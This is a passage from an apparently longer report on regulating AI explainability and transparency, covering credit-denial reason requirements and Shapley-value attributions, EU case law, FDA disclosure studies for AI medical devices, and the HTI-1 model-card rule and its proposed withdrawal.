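The second method gives exactly the Shapley values with all applicants as the baseline, because a scorecard is additive. If history changes first from the average to the applicant's points, the total drops from 154 to 129, a change of −25. If history changes last, the other three factors have already lowered the total to 114, and history lowers it to 89, again a change of −25. Each factor changes the total by the same amount in all 24 orders, so its Shapley value is the gap in the table.

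The first method gives the Shapley values for a different baseline, the people just above the cut-off. American regulators had approved two baselines for this calculation decades before anyone sold a SHAP tool to a bank, and they never said which was better. An applicant who wants to get through next time probably cares most about the people who barely made it. But few people score in that narrow band, so their averages will be noisier than the other baseline's, and they will shift whenever the lender moves the cut-off.

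### What a learned model changes

A machine-learned credit model still fits the regulation's definition of a credit scoring system, which covers anything that evaluates applicants "mechanically, based on key attributes". But both named methods begin with the applicant's score on each factor, and a learned model may not have one. It may combine hundreds of inputs in thousands of small decision trees without assigning a number of points to income. The lender first has to decide how to produce a score for each factor.

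Interactions make the choice matter. Suppose a new model keeps the points above but takes off another 12 when an applicant has both a short history and many recent inquiries. The applicant now scores 77. For simplicity, compare them with one reference person who has the average points of those just above the cut-off and doesn't trigger the deduction. Here are three reasonable ways to measure what each factor cost:

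| Method | Utilisation | History | Inquiries | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start with the reference person and change only this factor | −15 | −8 | −13 | −1 |
| Shapley value | −15 | −14 | −19 | −1 |
| Start with the applicant and repair only this factor | −15 | −20 | −25 | −1 |

The first method ranks utilisation first and inquiries second, the Shapley value reverses that order, and the last method ranks inquiries first and history second. On the old scorecard, all three would have given identical numbers. They differ here, without any error or change in the baseline, because they treat the 12 points differently. The first method leaves them out, the Shapley value splits them evenly between the two factors, and the last method assigns all 12 to each factor.

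Correlated inputs raise another difficulty, because some versions of the Shapley calculation can then attribute part of a low score to a factor the model doesn't use. Suppose the lender records how long people have lived at their address, but the model doesn't use it. People who have just moved also tend to have short credit histories. These versions fill in the factors that haven't been switched yet with values typical of people like this applicant. When a recent move is taken into account, the expected points for credit history fall, and the calculation attributes that drop to the address.

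The old commentary allows only reasons that relate to factors "actually scored", which rules out citing the address. The lender can use another version of the calculation, which fills in the missing factors from the baseline population, ignoring correlations between factors. But that version may run the model on people who can't exist, such as a 22-year-old with thirty years of credit history, and researchers have used such cases in the laboratory to fool explanation tools.

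The ranking of reasons also depends on how the lender groups inputs. A model with hundreds of inputs might have five that all describe card balances. If each lowers the applicant's score by 4 points and income lowers it by 6, income is the biggest single reason. If the lender adds the five together, card balances lower the score by 20 points and income drops to second. Adding them up seems more sensible, but the commentary doesn't address grouping, and a lender could group inputs in many ways.

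The computation also gets harder as the number of factors grows. With four factors there are 16 combinations of switched and unswitched factors to evaluate, and with 40 there are more than a trillion. Fast exact methods exist for models built from decision trees, but for many other models the tools only estimate the values from a sample, so two runs can rank factors with similar values differently.

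So whether a new method is allowed depends on how "substantially similar" is interpreted. In the scorecard example, the two approved methods disagree about the top reason, and a new method's results only have to be substantially similar to those of one of them. No regulator has said how much disagreement is too much. Mahale's proposal for interpretability evidence would require at least 80% of defensible analyses to yield the same statement, and a tolerance for credit could take a similar form. Regulation B doesn't prevent the CFPB from setting one.

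### A test of the commercial tools

FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, and the Stanford economists Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess ran the best-known test of explainability tools that lenders can buy, published as *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*. Seven companies took part: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. The researchers also tried open-source methods. They used credit bureau data and models of differing complexity, and asked which inputs had led the models to refuse particular applicants.

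They judged the answers on fidelity, consistency and usability. Fidelity, which here means roughly the same as faithfulness, was whether the inputs a tool identified mattered to the model's prediction. Consistency was how far the answers agreed across tools and models. Usability included whether the information would help a refused applicant get accepted later.

Some of the tools did well on fidelity, with both simple and complex models. This is evidence that lenders can give honest reasons for machine-learned decisions. But the results depended on which tool a lender chose and how it used it, and no tool was best at everything. Different tools could also identify different inputs for the same applicant, partly because so many variables in a credit file overlap. If two tools pick different measures of card debt, the difference hardly matters once someone translates both into plain English.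 It matters more if one tool picks card debt and the other picks length of credit history.

The test can't show what lenders do in practice. The companies knew researchers would grade them, and a vendor's best work on a research dataset may differ from the software a small lender is running three years after installing it. The test does show that outsiders can test faithfulness in credit with existing methods, which makes the lack of any such requirement look more like a choice than a technical necessity.

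In a related paper, *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Spiess and the economist Scott Nelson argue that regulators should often avoid tools that summarise a model's average behaviour while losing as little information as possible. A regulator worried about one kind of harm, such as a gap between racial groups, does better with a tool aimed at that harm, even if it describes the rest of the model badly. A single faithfulness score would not be enough for every purpose, because a tool could score well overall and still be wrong about the applicants the regulator cares about most.

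### How lenders and their suppliers responded

Some suppliers redesigned the model, commonly by constraining it so that each input can push the score in only one direction. Higher card utilisation, for example, can then lower a score or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. Equifax, one of the three national credit bureaus, built NeuroDecision on this principle, using a neural network constrained so that it can produce reasons for each score. These constraints rule out some misleading letters. If a letter names high utilisation as a reason, reducing it can't lower the applicant's score.

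Monotonicity constraints don't make the reasons unique, though. The 12-point deduction in the example satisfies the constraint, since a shorter history and more inquiries can only lower the score, and the three methods still disagreed. Only a model with no interactions removes the problem. Using one is much the same as going back to a scorecard, which Rudin would say is no great loss for this kind of data.

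Others kept their model and added an explanation to it. Zest AI, for instance, sells software that traces a machine-learned decision back to its inputs and turns the result into reasons for the letter. The credit-score companies have long supplied reason codes, which are short, numbered stock phrases that a lender's system can print automatically. VantageScore runs a public website where people can look up its codes. Codes make letters cheap and consistent, but they add another step where accuracy can be lost, because somebody has to decide which phrase covers which of several hundred inputs.

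Regulation B comes with sample forms that list common reasons for refusal, and the easiest way for a lender to give a reason is to tick the nearest one. Consumer Compliance Outlook points out that the forms are only samples, and that a lender whose real reasons aren't on the list should change it. But a lender that had refused someone because of patterns in their bank account might be tempted to tick "income insufficient" anyway, because it is on the form and sounds normal. The notice would pass a check that only counted reasons, but it would break the rule on accuracy, and the applicant would have no way of knowing that the reason was wrong.

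For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) interviewed 20 people who work with AI in finance and asked them to rank accuracy, compliance, cost, speed and ease of understanding. Most treated accuracy and compliance as prerequisites for considering the other three. One consultant who certifies AI systems called compliance an "unbreachable barrier to entry" and said that a system without explainability wouldn't get approval. Another interviewee said the explanations were "for the regulator mostly".

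Two of them said that European banking supervisors don't allow black-box models in decision-making at all. They didn't cite a rule for this, and the AI Act treats credit scoring as a high-risk use without banning complex models. But a bank that expects its supervisor to reject a black-box model has the same reason to choose a simple one as it would if a statute banned black-box models.

One interviewee had worked under looser rules at a bank in Asia that scored customers on data such as app logins and cash machine use. The interviewee said the model helped the bank expand its credit card base by 40%. But when the data scientists showed SHAP charts to the business team, "the business would not understand it", because the team was used to regression coefficients. The interviewee eventually sorted the inputs by hand into those that helped, those that hurt and those whose effect was complicated.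 An American lender using the same model would have to name cash machine use in its letters, just as it would have to name the age of a car.

Some firms now use a language model for that translation. One interviewee used one to make Shapley values "more humanly understandable", and another warned that such text may have little to do with the input and needs constant manual checking. Errors can therefore come from the underlying model, the Shapley values or the prose. Evite and colleagues interviewed a small, mostly European sample, recruited partly through personal contacts, so the study can't show how common any of this is. But it suggests that the person who writes the final sentence may have had little involvement in the calculation.

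### Guidance comes and goes

American regulators at first stressed how easily the old rule could accommodate new models. In a blog post summarised by Consumer Compliance Outlook, the CFPB noted that a lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted, or stick to any particular list of reasons. In an earlier joint statement, the banking agencies took a similar line on alternative data, saying that lenders could generally explain decisions that used the cash flow in someone's bank account.

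The bureau was stricter in two later circulars. In May 2022 it told lenders that they may not use a complex algorithm if it leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, and that a model's opacity does not excuse them. A footnote added that post-hoc explanations only approximate the model, so a lender that relies on them must be able to check that the approximation is accurate, which may be impossible with some models. This is about as close as American credit law has come to a faithfulness test, though the footnote set no numerical threshold.

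The September 2023 circular says a lender can't just tick the closest reason on the sample form's checklist if it wasn't the actual reason for the decision. If an algorithm turned someone down because of their profession, the bureau wrote, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be enough. Nor would "purchasing history" be enough for a customer whose limit was cut because of particular things they had bought. The circular told lenders to be specific even, and perhaps especially, when the true reason might surprise the applicant.

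In May 2025 the CFPB, under new leadership, withdrew 67 guidance documents at once, including both circulars. The Act, the regulation and the commentary did not change, so a lender that sends out false reasons still breaks the same law. The withdrawal did remove the regulator's stated view of how that law applies to algorithms, including the clearest written warning about post-hoc explanations. A lender's lawyer could still reach the same conclusion from the commentary's wording on accuracy, but it would take more argument.

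The bureau amended Regulation B in April 2026 but left the section on reasons unchanged. The amendments concern discouraging people from applying, special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, and above all disparate impact, the doctrine that a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group. Under the amended rule, the Act doesn't provide for disparate-impact claims. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the amendments took effect on 21 July 2026 and that briefing in a court challenge will run into January 2027.

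This indirectly weakens one of the two purposes the Senate gave for requiring reasons. Refusal letters that all cite the same odd factor might once have helped show that the factor excluded one group without good reason. Under the CFPB's current reading, that effect no longer violates the Act unless the lender designed or used the factor as a proxy for a protected trait in order to favour or harm people on that basis. Applicants can still learn from the letters why they were refused.

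Bank supervisors have loosened their guidance too. From 2011, the main document on checking models was a Federal Reserve letter, SR 11-7. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and the two other federal bank regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it isn't enforceable. Supervisors won't criticize a bank just for ignoring it, but they can still act if managing models poorly leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

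SR 26-2 mentions interpretability once. Validators normally assess whether the theory behind a model makes sense. When that isn't practical, the guidance offers "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models as alternatives. It doesn't name a measure or say what a good result would be. It also says that a bank that buys a model may not get the code, data or method behind it, but should still develop an understanding of the design and keep checking the results.

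A footnote in the regulators' guidance on checking models excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks should use their existing risk management to choose suitable controls for them. If a bank let a language model turn down loan applications, Regulation B would still require it to give every rejected applicant accurate reasons, since the rule has no exception for any technology. But the guidance would not cover the language model, even though its reasons are the hardest to check.

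The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has since issued an AI framework. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for tougher financial regulation, says the framework ignores the risk of AI refusing creditworthy people without a clear reason, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). The group wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models. Lenders must already give applicants an explanation in most cases. The audits would change more, because applicants currently see the lender's letter but not the model, and only the bank and its supervisor can compare the two.

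Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that Colorado will instead require banks, from 1 January 2027, to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show people all the data the AI used to refuse them, and let them correct mistakes. Listing all the data requires no baseline or Shapley values, so two banks with the same model should produce the same list. But the list can be long, and an applicant who gets 300 data points will find it easier to spot a wrong address than to work out which entry led to the refusal.

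### The European court's answer

The leading European case began with a phone contract worth ten euros a month. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) reports that an Austrian mobile operator turned away a customer, known in court papers as CK, because an automated assessment by the scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit standing too weak. CK asked the company how it had reached that result. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and an Austrian court found that the company hadn't supplied it.

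On 27 February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what a company must tell a person about an automated decision. The company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Providing the algorithm or a description of every step in the computation isn't enough, because most people couldn't follow either. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed material to the court or the data protection authority, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

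Under Regulation B, an American lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without further explanation, while the ruling requires a European company to say how it used the information. The ruling is vaguer about how to choose reasons. The American commentary gives lenders two formulas for this, and the European court gave none. The court did suggest that a company might meet its duty by telling people how far different data would have changed the result.

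That suggestion would matter to the invented applicant, who scored 89 on the original scorecard. Suppose the cut-off is 120. The first American method produces a letter that names utilisation and inquiries. If the applicant matched the average of people who just passed on both, the score would rise by 15 and 13 points to 117, and the lender would refuse them again, even though the letter was accurate. A European-style answer would have to include the fact that fixing those two things wasn't enough, and that a longer credit history would have made up the difference.

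The court's approach avoids the need to pick a baseline, but somebody still has to choose which changes to mention, because many combinations would get the applicant to 120. One of the people Evite and colleagues interviewed also said that finding such combinations can take "a very expensive search" when the model is big.

The blog SmarterArticles collects several research papers from 2026 that give reasons to doubt how much the ruling has achieved. A Polish legal scholar calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction", and three researchers in Germany argue that, for mathematical reasons, people can't use the most popular explanation methods to find out whether the decision about them was wrong. Shapley values, for example, divide up whatever score the model produced, and they still add up when the score rests on a mistake. If the credit bureau had mixed up the applicant's file with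 a stranger's and added six inquiries, the calculation would still give −13 for inquiries. The applicant might notice that they hadn't applied for any credit that year, but only if the letter mentioned inquiries.

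## Medical devices and voluntary disclosure by manufacturers

American lenders must give reasons for each refusal, but companies that make AI-enabled medical devices do not have to give reasons for each output. The FDA reviews evidence about a device before it goes on sale, then publishes a summary. The manufacturer largely decides how much that summary reveals about the model. Devices are therefore a good case for studying what companies disclose when a regulator recommends transparency without requiring it.

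### What binds manufacturers and what is only advice

Nearly all AI-enabled devices reach the American market through a process called 510(k) clearance. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found that 668 of 691 had taken this route. The manufacturer has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale, but doesn't have to show that patients do better. The predicate doesn't have to use AI. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) found that 50 of the 141 main predicates behind the 2024 clearances were not machine-learning devices.

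Federal regulations also set minimum contents for the public 510(k) summary, which the manufacturer writes. The summary must describe the device and its intended use, compare it with the predicate, and briefly discuss any tests that support the claim of equivalence. It doesn't have to include the number of images used to train the model or the ages of the test patients. For some types of device, such as software that moves urgent scans to the top of a radiologist's list, the labelling must also summarise the performance tests, including their statistical uncertainty. These duties are binding, but they concern accuracy rather than the reasons for any one output.

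Most of what the FDA has written about transparency in AI is advice. In 2021 it published ten principles of good machine-learning practice with its Canadian and British counterparts. According to Almarie and colleagues, these include software engineering, representative data and monitoring after deployment. One principle is that users should get clear, essential information. Another concerns how well the doctor and the model perform together, including whether people can interpret the outputs.

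In 2024 the same three regulators added principles on transparency, which they define as how clearly a maker communicates appropriate information to the people who need it. That information covers the device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. The maker of a large neural network can reasonably say that the logic isn't available.

The most detailed advice is in the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. It includes an example of a model card, a short structured summary of what a model is for, how its maker developed and tested it, and where it may fail. The cover labels the recommendations nonbinding and the draft "Not for Implementation". The FDA also hadn't settled what the cards should contain, since Healthcare IT News' *FDA offers new draft guidance to developers of AI-enabled medical devices*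 reports that it asked for comments on what information users should receive.

Nearly two years later, the guidance was still a draft. For the 2026 fiscal year, the FDA put it on its B-list of documents to publish if resources allowed. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finishing it is now among the agency's top priorities for the year that began in October 2026. Two large trade associations had complained that the draft partly repeats existing guidance, according to *Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions* (McCarty, 2025). Even the final version will only be advice, though FDA reviewers may well ask a company that ignores it for the missing information.

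The FDA is consulting separately on devices that use generative AI and issued a discussion paper on them in August (FDA, 2026). The proposed framework sorts devices by how independently they act and how much a wrong output would matter. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports that approach in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). Like Canada's questionnaire, the framework grades a product's risk rather than its explanations.

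### The 17-item score

In 2025 Mehta and colleagues published the broadest attempt to measure what device makers disclose. They read 1,012 public summaries for AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised up to December 2024, and gave each summary an AI Characteristics Transparency Reporting score. The score runs from 0 to 17 and covers 17 categories of information about how the maker developed the model and how well it performs.

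The average was 3.3. Nearly half of the devices had no clinical study in their summaries, and more than half had no performance metric. A separate study of 903 devices similarly found that clinical studies were available for 55.9% of them at the time of clearance, according to Hayes (2025), in *Study*.

Scores rose by 0.88 points after the 2021 principles (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.23), so chance is an unlikely explanation. The rise amounts to less than one extra item per summary, and the principles may not have caused all of it. Hospitals and medical journals were also asking harder questions about AI by then, and the products were changing. Mehta and colleagues had no comparison group of devices to which the principles didn't apply, so 0.88 is probably a generous estimate of the principles' effect.

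Such a count gives every item equal weight. Suppose one summary names the type of algorithm and gives the size, source and dates of the training data. Another gives only the share of actual cases the device detects, the share of healthy people it correctly identifies as healthy, and the ages of the test patients. The first discloses more items, but a hospital choosing a product would probably learn more from the second.

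A total can also stay nearly the same while its parts move in opposite directions. Lin and colleagues compared devices cleared before 2021 with later ones. The share whose makers put test data online rose from 1.6% to 28.4%, and the share with a check for demographic bias rose from 2.5% to 19.3%. But the share with a reported safety assessment fell from 36.8% to 13.4%, and the share with a peer-reviewed publication fell from 43.7% to 31.9%. Part of the drop in publications may be because newer devices have had less time to accumulate them. The lack of time can't explain the drop in safety assessments, which belong in the summary from the start.

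The most recent summaries still leave out basic facts. Almarie and colleagues found that the summaries for only 49 of the 168 devices the FDA authorised in 2024 reported both sensitivity (the share of real cases the device detects) and specificity (the share of people without the condition who correctly test negative). Only 26 summaries (15.5%) gave the patients' race or ethnicity, though an earlier review had found 3.6% for devices authorised up to 2023.

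The 17-item score measures transparency disclosure and hardly covers explainability. A point for disclosing something also doesn't show that it is true.

### Europe and Japan

European law requires even less public disclosure from most manufacturers. They must publish a summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and devices in the highest risk class, as *The AI cycle of health inequity and digital ageism* explains, so most AI devices are exempt. In *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, Fehr, Citro and colleagues (2024) examined what companies had voluntarily published about 14 radiology products in the second-highest risk class. They used public documents to answer 55 questions about each product, giving 1 point for full information, 0.5 for partial information and 0 for none.

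The totals ran from 6.4% to 60.9%, with a median of 29.1%. Vara, a German breast-screening product, did best with 33.5 points out of 55. SenseCare Lung Pro, which looks for nodules and pneumonia, got 3.5. What companies left out is more informative than the totals:

| Information | Products with at least some of it, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| Type of input and output | 14 |
| Performance results | 10 |
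| Comparison with a human expert | 8 |
| Where the training data came from | 5 |
| Patient groups that call for caution | 4 |
| Potential harm | 1 |
| Tests of the model's explanations | 1 |
| Monitoring for bias | 0 |

The method was rough. One researcher did all the scoring, spent at most ten minutes on each company's website, and excluded paywalled papers and papers with no co-author from the company. A good independent trial would therefore not have raised a product's score. The lowest scores went to products whose makers had published no papers, so the scale partly measures whether a company tends to publish research. The ten-minute limit may still be realistic, because a busy hospital buyer might not search for much longer.

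In Japan the main public document is the package insert, which the law requires for every device. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* (Kikuchi, Walston et al., 2026) examined the inserts for all 20 AI radiology products that the country had approved by the end of 2024. None gave the age, sex and nationality or ethnicity of the patients in standalone tests of the software, and 16 gave only the number of cases. The review recorded whether each item was present and deliberately didn't combine the items into a score.

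Performance figures were more common in the inserts, but a reader can still learn very little from them. One breast ultrasound program found 100% of the cases with a lesion, but its specificity per case was 2.2%, meaning that it also marked something in nearly every healthy patient. The program works on live video, so one wrongly marked frame was probably enough to make a case count as a false positive. The company printed both numbers, but most checklists would have given credit for disclosure to a summary with only the 100%.

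### Confidential evidence and what the public can see

A low score may reflect a sparse public summary rather than poor testing, as Diab and Lotter argued in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* in 2025. They distinguish the rigour of a submission, which the FDA reads in confidence, from the openness of the public summary. If a summary gives no sensitivity figure, the company may never have measured sensitivity, or it may have given the FDA the figure without publishing it. Only the company and the FDA can tell which. Lin and colleagues also accept that summaries may omit data that the FDA received.

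An earlier trial of the European questionnaire gives some support to this view. In *Piloting a Survey-Based Assessment of Transparency and Trustworthiness* (Fehr, Jaramillo-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2022), developers of three medical AI tools answered the questions themselves and then joined a call to clear up gaps. The tools scored 67%, 67% and 59%, about twice the median that the later study got from public documents. One company said it had checked whether its tool worked equally well for different groups of patients and had found no differences, but it couldn't share the details. The developers often cited business constraints as their reason for withholding information. The comparison proves little, because only three developers volunteered, the questions were somewhat different, and two of the tools weren't yet on sale. Still, the gap is in the direction that Diab and Lotter would predict.

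The trial run also exposed a flaw in the scoring. A developer who admitted that the company had followed no ethical guidelines got 0 points for transparency on that question, the same as one who refused to answer. If buyers used such a scale, a company would gain nothing by admitting something embarrassing.

The objection is valid, but a hospital buying a device still can't use confidential evidence to compare two products or to find out whether the test patients were much younger than its own. This is Craige's argument for fixed lists, and it holds even if every file at the FDA is excellent.

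Those files are also likely to contain limited clinical evidence. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) searched for clinical evidence on every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial. Twelve of those had posted results, and twelve had led to a peer-reviewed paper. Most of the trials measured accuracy or another stand-in for health, and only three measured what happened to patients, such as whether they died, became seriously ill or returned to hospital.

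Abulibdeh and colleagues probably missed some trials in these counts, because they took the trial registrations from links in the FDA's summary pages. They could easily have overlooked trials that a company didn't mention there or began after clearance, a weakness that Diab and Lotter identify. Abulibdeh's team also searched the medical literature by product name for studies of patient outcomes, which makes the count of three somewhat more reliable than the count of 34. They note that a lack of published evidence doesn't necessarily mean that the FDA's oversight is poor.

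Even so, secrecy explains a missing accuracy figure much better than it explains a missing trial of patient outcomes. A company that had shown its software saves lives would want to publicize it. More likely, few companies ran such a trial, since trials are expensive, 510(k) clearance doesn't require one, and, as Abulibdeh and colleagues note, insurers pay for cleared devices regardless. Most manufacturers therefore don't have to supply an explanation or proof that patients benefit.

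Monitoring after sale doesn't fill the gap. The FDA keeps a database of reports about devices that have malfunctioned or hurt someone. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examines the database's entries on AI devices authorised from 2010 to 2023 and finds many of them incomplete, vague or inaccurate. The entries contain nothing about the risks most specific to AI, such as training data that doesn't resemble the patients.

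### Thresholds for accuracy but not for explanations

None of the three jurisdictions appears to require explanations to meet a metric. The FDA's binding labelling rules deal with performance, and its principles and draft guidance set no minimum for how faithful an explanation must be. Europe does not yet have a harmonised standard for AI medical devices. *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union* (Semedo, Valpaços and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 studies and lists explainability among the areas where the lack of accepted standards is most noticeable. It also reports that some companies use FDA guidance to navigate the European process, so that guidance may matter outside the FDA's jurisdiction.

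A Japanese product from Fujifilm searches a hospital's archive for past scans that resemble a new one. The package insert says that the company tested the software on 30 cases and that it met the success criterion of 70%, but it doesn't give the actual result, so a reader can't tell whether it was 71% or 99%. If a regulator set a pass mark for explanations, it would need to make companies publish the measured value as well as whether the product passed.

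### How manufacturers responded

The most common response was to meet the legal minimum and not follow most of the advice. This is closest to paper compliance, although companies were complying only with the rule on summaries, since the principles were voluntary. Some companies are less cautious in their marketing. Almarie and colleagues cite a review which found that nearly a fifth of AI devices on the American market were advertised with capabilities beyond the use the FDA had cleared.

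Some products do include added explanations. Another Fujifilm product, for example, shows suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays as a heatmap, a coloured overlay on the image. But only one of the 14 European products had any public evidence that its maker had tested the explanations. These studies show no sign that anyone redesigned a model to make it easier to follow, though a redesign would have been hard to detect because so few summaries describe the model. Most of the products also read medical images, where simple models are hardest to substitute.

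Manufacturers had nothing to gain from gaming the scores, because researchers calculated them afterwards and neither the FDA nor any buyer attached consequences to them. The modest rise after 2021 is therefore probably genuine, but it doesn't show how companies would behave if a sale depended on reaching 10 out of 17.

One way for software to avoid FDA review depends on its explainability. Whether software counts as a device depends on its intended use. For example, a program that transcribes a doctor's notes would probably fall outside the FDA's remit until it also began to suggest diagnoses (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025). In 2016, Congress also excluded some software that advises health professionals, provided they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. *AI as health care*, a commentary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, says that the FDA has been relaxing its oversight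 of such tools.

A company can therefore avoid review by making its product easier to check, which gives it a stronger reason to explain outputs than anything in the 2021 principles. It also has a reason to overstate how much doctors can check, and without a review the FDA may never test that claim. The exclusion doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so the radiology companies that make about three-quarters of AI devices can't use it. In 2026 the FDA also rejected a petition to exempt some radiology detection software from 510(k) review, according to RAPS's newsletter *This Week at FDA*.

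## The 31-item disclosure rule for hospital software and its withdrawal

Makers of medical devices mostly choose what to publish about their models, but since January 2025 a federal rule known as HTI-1 has required makers of American health-record software to provide 31 items of information about each predictive tool they supply. These tools include sepsis alerts and scores that estimate whether a patient will soon be readmitted. In October 2026 the agency that wrote the rule decided to scrap the list, and the requirement ends on 28 December.

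### How the list reached hospitals

The agency is the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services. It runs a certification programme for the software in which hospitals keep patients' records. Certification is voluntary for vendors, but hospitals rely on certified products to take part in some Medicare programmes. More than 96% of hospitals use certified software, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

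ONC published HTI-1 in January 2024 (ONC, 2024), and developers had until 31 December to meet its new criterion if they wanted to keep their basic certification. The criterion broadly covered any technology that learns relationships from training data and then supports a decision with a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. ONC gave examples in its official guide to the criterion, *Decision support interventions* (2024), but left each developer to decide whether a particular product met the definition. A developer that wanted to avoid the 31-item list could therefore start by reading the definition narrowly.

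The rule called the 31 items "source attributes", though most people, including ONC later on, called the result a model card. The items fell into nine groups:

| Group | Items | What the card had to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Who developed the tool, who funded it, what it produces and what type of output that is |
| Purpose | 4 | Intended use, patients, users and role in the decision |
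| Cautions | 2 | Uses to avoid, and known risks and limits |
| Development | 4 | Who was in the training data, whether the tool uses data such as race or sex, how representative the data were and how relevant to the intended setting |
| Fairness process | 2 | How the developer tried to make the output fair and to reduce bias |
| External validation | 4 | Who tested the tool on outside data, where, how and on which patients |
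| Performance figures | 5 | Validity and fairness on the developer's own data, the same on outside data, and any studies of effects on patients |
| Monitoring | 4 | How the developer tracks validity and fairness over time, and results for both in local data |
| Updates | 2 | How and how often the developer updates the tool, and how often it corrects problems |

Nearly all of the items are transparency disclosures. None gives the reasons for a single output, so even a fully completed card would not have helped a nurse understand why a sepsis alert had flagged a particular patient. The list also didn't require a full account of the model's inputs. The item on inputs covered nine kinds of patient data, including race, language, sex, date of birth and social circumstances. A sepsis model's card therefore had to disclose whether the model used race, but not whether it used temperature or blood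 pressure.

HTI-1 came closer to requiring explainability in a separate duty to manage risks. Developers had to analyse each tool for risks related to eight characteristics, including "intelligibility", and then reduce those risks. The rule included no method for measuring intelligibility and no minimum level.

### What counted as a completed card

Who had to fill in the card depended on how the tool had reached the hospital. A hospital might have four predictive tools in its record system. The record vendor wrote the first. Another company wrote the second, but the record vendor offers it as part of its own product. The hospital bought the third directly from a start-up and connected it to the records. The hospital's data scientists built the fourth.

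Under ONC's guidance, the record vendor had to supply the information for the first two. For the other two, it only had to provide fields that somebody else could fill in, even if the results appeared in the same place on the screen. The start-up was not seeking certification, so the rule did not require it to fill them in. A doctor might see four similar alerts, of which only two were sure to have anything on their cards. When HTI-1 came out, HIMSS, a health-technology association, said in its *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) that it expected attribution for outside companies' tools to become an issue.

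Some hospitals seem to have thought the rule required more of them than it did. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, part of a handbook on AI governance for academic medical centres, says a hospital that builds its own readmission model must be able to provide all 31 attributes. ONC's guide contains no such duty. It requires record vendors to let hospitals enter the information, but leaves the content to the hospitals. The misreading may have done some good, since a hospital that documents its own model is better able to notice when the model goes wrong.

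Developers often lacked some of the information, and for 11 of the 31 items the rule explicitly required them to indicate when none was available. These were all four items on external validation, the figures for validity and fairness on outside data, the references to effects on patients, the two results from local data and both items on updates. A developer that had never tested its sepsis alert outside the hospital where it was trained could comply by saying so.

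Those 11 items include most of what a cautious buyer would want to know. A hospital can find the developer's name on the invoice and usually the intended use in the brochure, but it has much more difficulty learning whether the alert works on patients from elsewhere. An entry of "not available" for external validation is still useful, because the hospital can draw its own conclusion. However, counting items gives that entry the same weight as a careful study of six hospitals.

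In September 2024 ONC also allowed developers to mark other items "Unknown" if they had made a diligent effort to find the answer. It meant this for tools that developers had deployed many years earlier and for published formulas such as APACHE IV, which scores the severity of illness in intensive care. A vendor that programs such a formula from a journal article may not have access to the original patients' data, and so can't describe how representative those patients were. The exception is sensible, but ONC didn't define how much effort counted as diligent.

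From March 2024, a developer satisfied the criterion by attesting to a certification body that its software conformed. The body verified that the developer had attested. It also reviewed a summary of the developer's risk management before issuing a certificate, but it did not have to check the performance figures on a card against any data.

ONC also didn't prescribe which figures to give, so two accurate cards could be impossible to compare. Suppose 100 of a hospital's next 1,000 patients will develop sepsis. Tool A raises 400 alerts and catches 80 of the cases. Tool B raises 100 alerts and catches 50. If A's vendor reports that its tool finds 80% of cases and B's vendor reports that 50% of its tool's alerts are right, both have filled in the box for validity. The buyer still doesn't know that B finds only half the cases, or that four out of five of A's alerts are false. Craige's main argument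 for the list was that it let purchasing staff compare vendors, but they could compare the numerical items only if the vendors happened to choose the same measure.

A regulator could fix this by naming two or three measures that every card must include. That would make the list more prescriptive, but ONC was about to move in the other direction.

### The proposal and the final rule

In December 2025, less than a year after the duty began, ONC proposed to end it as part of a much larger set of cuts. *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, the agency's page on the proposal, says that it would remove 34 of the programme's 60 criteria and revise seven. One of the seven was the criterion on decision support, from which ONC would "fully remove" the model cards. ONC would also remove the duty to manage risks. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*,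 a law firm's summary, gives two reasons for this part of the proposal: nobody had shown that the cards were clinically useful, and removing them fitted the White House's policy of deregulating AI.
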